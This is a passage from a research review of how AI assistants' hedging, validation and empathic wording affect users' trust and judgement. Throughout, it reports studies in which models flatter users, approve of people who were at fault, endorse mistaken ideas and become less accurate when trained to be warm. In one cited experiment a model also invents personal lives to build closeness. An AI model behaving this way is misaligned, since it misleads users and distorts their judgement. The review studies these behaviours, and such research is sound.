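These associations may not be effects of the hedges. Hard questions probably lead to both more hedging and more checking, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. They also could not see users searching the web or asking a friend, so the real effect on checking could be larger or smaller. The data suggest that ordinary users seldom respond to a hedge by questioning the assistant, whereas participants in the trivia game usually chose to look up hedged answers.

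A hedge is less useful if the user has no convenient way to resolve the doubt, and replies often give little help to users who want to check. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of the replies, but a web address in only 1.3%. The collections may have lost some links that users originally saw, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

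### Whether caution can increase overreliance

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, warned that a cautious manner may itself increase overreliance. Users who see a model hedge may come to trust its judgement in general and then check its answers less. Kim and colleagues were similarly concerned that hedges might make a system seem more trustworthy than it is.

The worry could apply to the hedged answer itself or to the assistant's other answers. For the hedged answer, the experiments found the opposite. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and reduced reliance in the trivia game. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such phrases lowered confidence, and at least the impersonal ones also lowered agreement.

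More plausibly, hedging some answers leads users to trust the unhedged ones more, which is sometimes justified. In the worked example, an unhedged answer from the selective assistant has a 10% chance of being wrong, half the overall error rate, so users should rely on it more. But if an assistant's hedges only look selective, its unhedged answers are no less likely to be wrong than the rest, and users who are reassured by the absence of a hedge will miss errors.

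Kim and colleagues added hedges at random, so some wrong answers had none. Their exploratory results allow a rough test of whether seeing hedges on other answers makes people more likely to accept these mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants who never saw hedges decided correctly 33.0% of the time. For wrong answers without a hedge, the figure was 32.8% among participants who saw impersonal hedges elsewhere and 43.6% among those who saw first-person ones. Participants who had seen the AI express doubt were therefore no more likely to accept its unhedged mistakes, and those who had seen first-person hedges may have been less likely to. These estimates come from separate analyses of small groups, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

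The best support for the worry comes from the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested. With shaded words, participants' agreement with the AI rose from about 83% to 89% when it was right and from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The diagram of reasoning steps led people to check less. But these displays were elaborate graphics for inspecting the AI's reasoning, which is quite different from a cautious tone.

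Most of these experiments also tested blunter hedges than assistants often use by default. "I'm not sure" openly admits doubt, while GPT-5.3 Instant's reply about dating used the milder "usually some mix of". Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that hedges are more persuasive when they suggest that something is likely ("probably") or express a personal view ("I feel like"). A reply full of mild hedges could seem thoughtful and convince the user more than a reply with a plain "I'm not sure".

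Familiarity may also matter. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment answered eight questions in about 20 minutes, while many people consult the same assistant every day. A user who has spent months seeing an assistant admit doubt, and has rarely caught it in a mistake, has had far more opportunity to develop the trust that worried OpenAI.

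## How validation affects trust and judgement

Validation, unlike hedging, is about the user rather than the answer. When an assistant approves of how a user behaved in a quarrel, the user usually cannot check that judgement and has an obvious motive for believing it.

### How often models validate users

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, extended their earlier comparison of models and people to 11 models. They measured how often replies validated the user's emotions, gave indirect advice, or accepted the user's framing of a situation without question. A model's score for each habit is

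S = (1/|P|) Σ ( s_model(p) − s_human(p) ),

where P is a set of messages from users, and s is 1 if the reply to message p shows the habit and 0 if it does not. A score of zero means that the model does it as often as people do. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human experts at least 83% of the time. These are the averages for 3,027 requests for advice:

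| Habit | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirect advice | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

Validation is harder to defend when the user has behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000. On average, the models validated these posters 50 percentage points more often than human commenters did. The gap was 76 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash validated them about as often as people did.

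The models also tended to side with whoever was asking. For 1,591 disputes in which readers had sided with the poster, GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other party's point of view. Each model then judged both versions. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of disputes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

Some of this validation may come from accepting the user's account rather than from flattery. Anyone who hears only one side of a quarrel may reasonably believe it, and a wrongdoer's account can make what happened sound milder. Whatever the cause, two people in the same quarrel can each get the model's approval. Preference data probably contribute to this, since preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user slightly more often than rejected ones.

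Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also tested 11 models but measured something narrower, explicit approval of what a user did or planned to do. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time and models about 87%. Individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced. The abstract gives the average gap as "49% more often", but this means 49 percentage points, so the models approved more than twice as often as people did.

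The models also approved in 51% of cases where Reddit readers had blamed the poster. They approved in response to 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The figures for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved. The typical model took an explicit side on only about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, and the 87% approval rate applies only to those replies. Rates also depend on how people use a model. *Interaction context often increases sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports increases in sycophancy of up to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model had context beyond a single question, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer apps with the interface for developers.

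### Experiments on disputes

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how approval affects people. They published their analysis plans in advance.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, Reddit users had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had approved of their behavior. Participants didn't know the Reddit users' verdict. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The other, with 801 people, varied whether participants believed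 the reply came from a person or an AI.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales:

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real dispute, live chat |
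|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these effects were statistically significant. Approval changed people's judgement less when the dispute was real, perhaps because they knew far more about it than a short story could convey and had already made up their minds. A one-point shift after eight messages is still substantial.

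Participants' messages to the other person support the ratings. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Participants often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the source, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Seeming objective may make an adviser's approval more persuasive, but people may instead consider an adviser objective because they accept its verdict.

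#### Stance and tone compared

The effect remained when the reply was more neutral in tone. Whichever stance the reply took, tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. It significantly affected only trust in the model's integrity. Approval raised that trust less when the reply was warm, though this result was borderline.

Because each stance appeared in both tones, this experiment separates the effects of stance and tone better than most. It suggests that a company could make an assistant sound less warm and its approval would still influence users largely as before. But participants read only one reply about an imagined dispute, so the experiment can't rule out effects of tone in long conversations. Training a model to be warm is also a bigger change than rewording a reply, since it can alter what the model asserts.

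Believing that the adviser was human had a similarly limited effect. Participants trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points more when they thought it was human, but the reply influenced their judgement about equally whether they thought it came from a human or an AI.

#### Approval compared with criticism

These experiments compared approval with criticism and had no neutral group, so the differences they found could mean that approval made people feel more justified, that criticism made them feel less justified, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often interpreted one as implicit approval.

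It is also unclear who was at fault in the real disputes. Some participants were presumably in the right, so approval was accurate for them and their reluctance to apologise was reasonable. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval distorts judgement, because readers had already blamed the person whose role participants took, though those judgements of fault come mainly from one English-language forum.

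### When validation starts to cost trust

Another experiment seems to contradict the finding that people trust an approving assistant more. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, treated validation as a matter of degree. With help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, they wrote replies to imagined disputes at five levels:

| Level | Manner | Position on the user's view |
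|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective and challenging | Questions it |
| Neutral | Restrained and impersonal | Takes no side |
| Affirmative | Polite and mildly warm | Supports it to a limited extent |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, with praise | Sides with it |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive and deferential | Fully endorses and glorifies it |

The final samples, excluding inattentive respondents, were 501 people who read about personal disputes and 502 who read about disputes at work. Participants rated each reply for trust, competence and warmth, and on a new six-item scale of perceived sycophancy. The items include "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear" and a statement that the AI would have agreed even if the user had clearly been wrong.

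Participants rated replies as more sycophantic when the intended level of sycophancy was higher, and the increase was especially steep between affirmative and sycophantic replies. People could evidently distinguish support from flattery. The item on whether the reply aligned with the user's point of view is less well chosen, because a fair reply would also align with it when the user is right.

Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative replies than for critical ones, but fell once the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest in work disputes and disagreements about tasks, and somewhat milder in some personal relationships. Warmth also mostly peaked with affirmative replies, but in personal relationship disputes it rose again for the most effusive ones.

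#### Whether the findings conflict

Imagined disputes alone can't explain the difference, because two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments also used them, and approval raised trust in both.

Which replies the researchers compared probably matters more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that average trust is 4.0 for critical replies, 4.8 for affirmative ones, 4.4 for sycophantic ones and 3.9 for hyper-sycophantic ones. Researchers who compared critical with sycophantic replies would find that approval raises trust by 0.4 points, while those who compared affirmative with hyper-sycophantic replies would find that extra approval lowers it by 0.9. Both findings could therefore come from the same pattern.

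The flattery was probably less obvious in Cheng and colleagues' live chat than in Yu and Rau's two highest levels, which combine agreement with conspicuous flattery. In a later experiment modelled on that chat, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, in a polite, respectful and empathic tone. They did not ask it to praise the user. Because stance and tone change together across Yu and Rau's five levels, their results can't show which of the two reduced trust in the replies.

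Yu and Rau's participants could also compare replies, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants each saw only one stance. Yu and Rau's statistics imply that each person rated ten replies, probably all five levels for each of two disputes. Gushing praise is easier to notice next to a balanced answer.

But when the problem is their own, people still tend to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, even after comparing it with others. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that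 it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

People can distinguish between wanting to continue a conversation and trusting the advice. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, a study of 31 people discussing moral dilemmas, sycophantic replies increased participants' confidence and reduced open-minded thinking. Participants felt supported but found the conversations unproductive.

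Approval probably raises trust until it becomes conspicuous, and people probably tolerate more of it when their own relationships are at stake. Their distrust of conspicuous approval offers only limited protection, because a moderately supportive reply can earn their trust and still be wrong about who was at fault. Yu and Rau measured impressions of the AI, not whether participants changed their minds about the dispute.

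#### How ten models compare

Yu and Rau also gave 20 real disputes to ten models and collected five replies to each from every model. Half of the disputes came from workplaces and half from r/rant, a Reddit forum for complaints. The same ten models then scored the replies on the perceived-sycophancy scale. The paper's ranking falls into four rough groups:

| Perceived sycophancy | Models |
|---|---|
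| Highest, averaging above 4.30 out of 7 | GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.8 |
| Moderate to high | Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.6-Plus |
| Intermediate | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 |
| Lowest | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Most models sided with users more in personal disputes than in work disputes. The ranking depends on AI judges, which reproduced the order of the five levels in an earlier test but used the scale somewhat differently from people. The ranking is also a poor guide to later models from the same company. Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the least sycophantic models in *ELEPHANT*, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is near the top in this ranking. However, the two tests measured different things.

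### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation can't show whether an agreeable assistant changes a person's relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues' largest study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a fourth group used no chatbot. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement could do the most harm.

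The neutral chatbot supplies the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. These are the main differences between people with the agreeable chatbot and people with the neutral one:

- **Seeking advice.** Both groups preferred advice from friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the agreeable chatbot.
- **Feeling understood.** With the neutral chatbot, people felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the agreeable one, the gap was only 0.13.
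- **Satisfaction.** People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70.
- **Time with others.** There was no significant difference.

The effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. There was also no significant difference in intellectual humility or in how well people felt others understood them. The satisfaction result is consistent with a change in users' standards, where the people in their lives seem less understanding once a chatbot makes them feel understood with no effort.

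A shorter study found a similar effect on expectations. After discussing a problem with one of the two chatbots, 592 people thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

The researchers gave all the chatbots the same instructions about tone so that only their stance would vary. But they then removed any remaining validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. That second step may have removed sympathy for the user's feelings along with approval of their views, so tone could explain part of the results.

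In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. This suggests that criticism may account for part of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. However, the studies measured different outcomes, and people can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more.

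### Mistaken beliefs and practical decisions

Validation can also be studied in tasks that, unlike most quarrels, have a correct answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to find the faults in two machine-learning programs. For one program, each student used a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas. For the other, they used a chatbot that corrected them.

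Students achieved on average 49.29% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.78% with the agreeable one, and the latter result was not significantly better than leaving the program alone. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. But when the agreeable chatbot confirmed their mistaken ideas, they tried to fix the wrong fault. One student spent several turns trying to repair irrelevant code and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

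The students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, and 71% did not notice the difference in agreeableness. Some who noticed that the replies differed attributed this to their own questions. Several said that in everyday use they treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign. That precaution fails when a chatbot uses ordinary technical language to endorse a mistake. This also helps explain why Yu and Rau's participants could penalise obvious flattery while these students missed subtler agreement.

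The performance gap would probably be smaller with ordinary assistants. The system used the exercise solutions to identify students' misconceptions, then passed those misconceptions to both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot has no answer key and would miss some mistakes even if it never tried to please anyone.

#### Why agreement increases confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem: the user receives evidence selected to fit what they already believe. A small example shows the consequence. Suppose someone is 60% sure of being right, and an honest adviser would agree 90% of the time if they were right and 30% if they were wrong. By Bayes' theorem, agreement from this adviser multiplies the odds by three:

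(0.60/0.40) × (0.90/0.30) = 4.5,

which is a probability of about 82%. Now suppose that the adviser agrees 90% of the time in either case. Its agreement carries no information, and the user should remain 60% sure. A user who mistakes this adviser for the honest one will still move to 82%, and after three agreeing replies to about 98%, without having learned anything. The numbers are invented, but the error requires no vanity or carelessness, only a wrong belief about how the adviser selects its answers.

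#### Decisions that agreement did not distort

Agreeable advice doesn't always push people further in the direction they were leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decision problems from 30 areas of economics and the social sciences. Participants learned about a problem, said which way they were leaning, consulted an AI and made their final choice.

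The AI's advice was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measures. It used flattering language and offered disproportionately many considerations favouring the participant's initial leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning and brought their choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

One plausible explanation is that even lopsided advice contains some arguments the person hadn't considered. Someone who has already thought of most of the reasons for their choice may learn more from one opposing point than from three supporting ones. The approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' study seldom gave users opposing points. People's self-image may also depend less on an economic choice than on a quarrel with a friend, although Conlon and Schwardmann found the same pattern for moral and non-moral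 decisions.

The two lines of research therefore suggest that the risk to judgement is greatest when a reply endorses the user's view and leaves out the reasons against it. They do not establish that agreement in general distorts judgement. An assistant that says something kind and then raises a serious objection may do no harm.

### Whether warnings help

If people overrate agreeable advice because they misunderstand how the assistant selects it, telling them should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 2,610 people, who discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat:

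- **Basic.** The chatbot is AI, not human.
- **Sycophancy.** The chatbot is AI and may agree with and validate users even when they are wrong.
- **Impact.** The sycophancy warning, plus a statement that such behavior has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no significant effect on anything. The table gives the effects of the other two compared with no label, in standard deviations:

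| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

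Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence, but their data don't rule out a small reduction. The labels lowered people's sense of being in the right by nearly as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's competence, though only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter, and the margins of error for feeling in the right extend past that, to 0.19 and 0.20. The impact label almost certainly did not meaningfully increase willingness to repair, however.

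Neither warning made people feel less understood by the chatbot. Feeling understood may be why the chatbot influences them, and people may find an assistant's sympathy just as pleasant even when they know it agrees with everyone.

Changing the model's replies looks more promising, though the results in *ELEPHANT* are uneven. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less validating where appropriate, it became more validating toward Reddit posters whom readers had blamed. Rewriting those posts in the third person, so that the model was no longer addressing the person at fault, cut the gap between its validation rate and the human rate from 76 to 32 percentage points. Users can try this by describing a dispute as if it involved two strangers.

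Further training on preference data worked better still. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to favour validating replies only where people had validated the user. Before this training, the model validated blamed posters 58 points more often than humans did. Afterwards, it validated them slightly less often than humans did, but it also validated people making ordinary requests for advice 12 points less often. Training the model not to accept users' framing uncritically had almost no effect, perhaps because it would have to detect a doubtful assumption before challenging it.

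## What warm and empathic wording does to comfort and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues studied approval of what a user had done. An assistant can also be warm by responding to how the user feels, without approving of anything. People tend to find this comforting, but teaching a model to do it can make the model less accurate.

### The usual shape of an empathic reply

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, broke supportive replies down into ten moves:

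| Move | Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this" |
| Reappraisal | R | "that was out of your control" |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
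| Self-disclosure | – | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | – | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | – | "How are you feeling?" |

In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 answered the same posts, and human coders marked the phrases that made each move. The second study used 1,000 posts and newer models from the same three families. Its human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the coding.

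All six models restated the user's situation in at least 95% of their replies and validated the user's feelings in at least 89%. The older models gave advice in 89–99% of replies and the newer ones in 55–81%. The psychology graduates also restated the situation and gave advice in about 90% of their replies, so the models and people differed most clearly in the less common types of response. The older models never described a personal experience, while 17% of the graduates' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments did. The older models asked about the user's feelings or situation in at most 11% of their replies.

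The models also made their moves in a similar order. Gueorguieva and colleagues described the opening with a pattern of codes:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark makes an element optional, and a plus sign allows one or more moves from the brackets in any order. A reply coded XPVPAI fits the template because it expresses sympathy (X), restates and validates (PVP), and then gives advice and information (AI). The full template adds two more rounds of reassurance followed by advice. A shorter reply also fits if it ends where one of the earlier stages ends.

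GPT-4 Turbo's answer to a gamer whose rage had led to self-harm shows the pattern. The model wrote that it was sorry to hear about the problem, restated the problem, and said that feeling passionate about something enjoyable was understandable. It then gave six numbered suggestions, the last of which was to see a therapist or counsellor, and told the gamer that they were not alone.

| Writer | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply's moves that it covers |
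|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The researchers fitted the template to the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test of it. Only 11.7% of Reddit comments matched the template's opening, which excludes comments that begin with the writer's own experience or blunt advice.

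The template allows many different replies, and paraphrasing ties each one to the user's situation, so it is subtler than the "valid, valued, and cared for" of Anthropic's overtrained models. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how similar the models are, because the researchers gave them all the same prompt, to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences might vary more.

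In the first study, 500 people who did not know who wrote each reply rated the empathy of the models' replies at 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 and that of the graduates' replies at 3.71. Length cannot explain the gap, since the graduates wrote at least as much as the models on average. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains it, but they did not report whether replies that fit the template scored higher than replies that did not.

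In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, psychologist Mark Thornton offers a related explanation, comparing a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses. That average is often better than most individual guesses because their errors cancel out. Averaging would make replies more agreeable and more alike, which is what Gueorguieva and colleagues found.

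### Feeling heard, and by whom

Readers still prefer AI replies when the human writers have training. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4's replies with those of five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Readers who did not know who wrote the replies rated GPT-4's 0.83 points higher for compassion on a five-point scale. Among readers who did know, the gap was 0.38 points. In a further experiment, where readers were told who wrote each reply, GPT-4 scored 0.30 points higher for validation and 0.55 points higher for caring.

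These readers were judging replies to somebody else's problem, and the volunteers normally help people by telephone. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) instead reports a study that asked the people who received the replies. The study varied who wrote each reply separately from who recipients were told had written it. Recipients felt more heard by AI-written messages than by messages from untrained people, but less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were truthful, so recipients felt equally heard by AI and by people.

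Yin and colleagues credit the AI partly with avoiding excessive practical suggestions, but most of the replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues coded contained advice. The studies used different models and prompts, so empathic AI replies may not generally hold back on advice.

#### What the label changes

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, differed. Participants rated replies labeled as human more empathic and supportive. They gave lower ratings when they suspected the supposed human had used AI.

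The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I feel for you" is partly a claim about the author, while a suggestion can be useful whoever makes it. But an AI label can also affect how people rate practical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the label lowered ratings of reliability by about as much as ratings of empathy (0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations).

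People also tend to choose human sympathy over AI sympathy. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labelled. In the first three experiments, they chose the human reply 57–62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher.

The AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. It was 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the writers were undergraduate assistants, and about 0.2 when they were crisis workers and others picked for their skill. In the latter experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also included happy events and found a smaller AI lead for them.

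Knowing that sympathy comes from a machine sometimes helps. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 employed US adults, of support after minor slights such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged by an AI than by a human, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI and felt they got more than they expected. This second advantage may shrink as people get used to sympathetic chatbots. The studies measured feelings only immediately after the support.

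An experiment suggests that the default voice leaves out a source of closeness, self-disclosure. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers came either from real people or from Google's PaLM 2 playing invented students. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, the AI created more closeness than real people did, apparently because it disclosed more about itself. Labeling the partner as AI reduced the closeness but did not eliminate it. An honest assistant could not use this method, because PaLM 2 made up the lives it described.

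### Comfort over repeated conversations

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect readers to notice the template after several conversations. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, participants in a weight-loss programme often called the AI's messages more formulaic than a human coach's. One said the AI's messages seemed "more like filling in boxes".

But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot. This was the only measure taken in each session that rose over time, while mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. The study varied how much the chatbot agreed with people, not how sympathetic it sounded, so it cannot show how long sympathy alone would stay appealing.

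A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI varied the chatbot's manner by comparing text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that both the mode and the type of conversation influenced emotional dependence, and that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. But a spoken voice differs from sympathetic wording in many ways.

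*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared conversations with an AI and with a human listener, and concluded that AI support is better only for people who choose it. Talking to the AI also shifted the preferences of people who had not chosen it, so even brief contact may change what people want.

### How the voice differs from therapy

Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which medical professionals compared an AI's answers with those of doctors on a Reddit forum, without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and found the AI more empathic. Quartz (2026) objects that the doctors wrote short replies because they had other patients to see. The questions were also medical, so the result is weak evidence about therapy.

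Quartz also describes a study that compared ChatGPT-4 with 13 licensed therapists on written scenarios from couple therapy. The 830 people who rated the answers could not reliably tell the two apart and gave ChatGPT higher scores for warmth and connection. But these raters were neither clinicians nor clients, and their ratings may not reflect whether the answers would help a couple.

Clinicians' own criteria give a more mixed picture, since models in *DistressBench* were much better at showing compassion than at calming the situation.

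Therapists also validate feelings, usually as one part of a longer process. Suppose someone says a friend has not replied for two days and must hate them. A reply that follows the template would restate the worry, call it understandable and suggest sending another message. A cognitive behavioural therapist might also call the worry understandable, then ask what else could explain the silence and whether the friend has gone quiet before. The person tests the belief and may learn to test the next one alone. If the therapist stopped at "that's understandable", the person could easily hear it as agreement that the friend hates them.

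Models sometimes offer another interpretation, which Gueorguieva and colleagues call reappraisal. But a model that offers one without asking questions must guess what happened. The researchers' test allowed only one reply, which discourages questions, so models may ask more in longer conversations.

Models also talk more than human listeners do. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, the AI wrote an average of 57 words per turn and the person seeking support wrote 29. Human listeners averaged 15 words and the person 21. People therefore contributed about a third of the words when talking to the AI and almost 60% when talking to a human. They still wrote more per turn to the AI, despite its long replies, and the human listeners' short turns don't prove that they listened better.

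Users don't always want or need to be challenged. One user quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found comfort in a chatbot until it switched to generic crisis responses, which "made things worse". This person wanted to vent and be heard, and might have found probing questions just as unwelcome. The lack of challenge matters most when someone keeps returning with the same mistaken belief.

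### Training a model to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) included such mistaken beliefs in its tests. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

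To check that the training worked, the researchers used a smaller model to calculate whether each reply was more likely to follow phrases such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions that have correct answers. Errors rose on all four tests:

- **Medical knowledge (MedQA):** 8.6 percentage points.
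- **Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA):** 8.4 points.
- **Conspiracy theories and disinformation (Disinfo):** 5.4 points.
- **General knowledge (TriviaQA):** 4.9 points.

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and the average relative increase was 60%. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which probably describe the worse combinations of model, task and message.

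In its summary of the study (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, while a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response". Someone who believed that reply could delay calling for help.

#### Sadness and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal statements to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, while others expressed closeness or deference to the model, or described how much was at stake. In another version the user proposed a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

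| User's message | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

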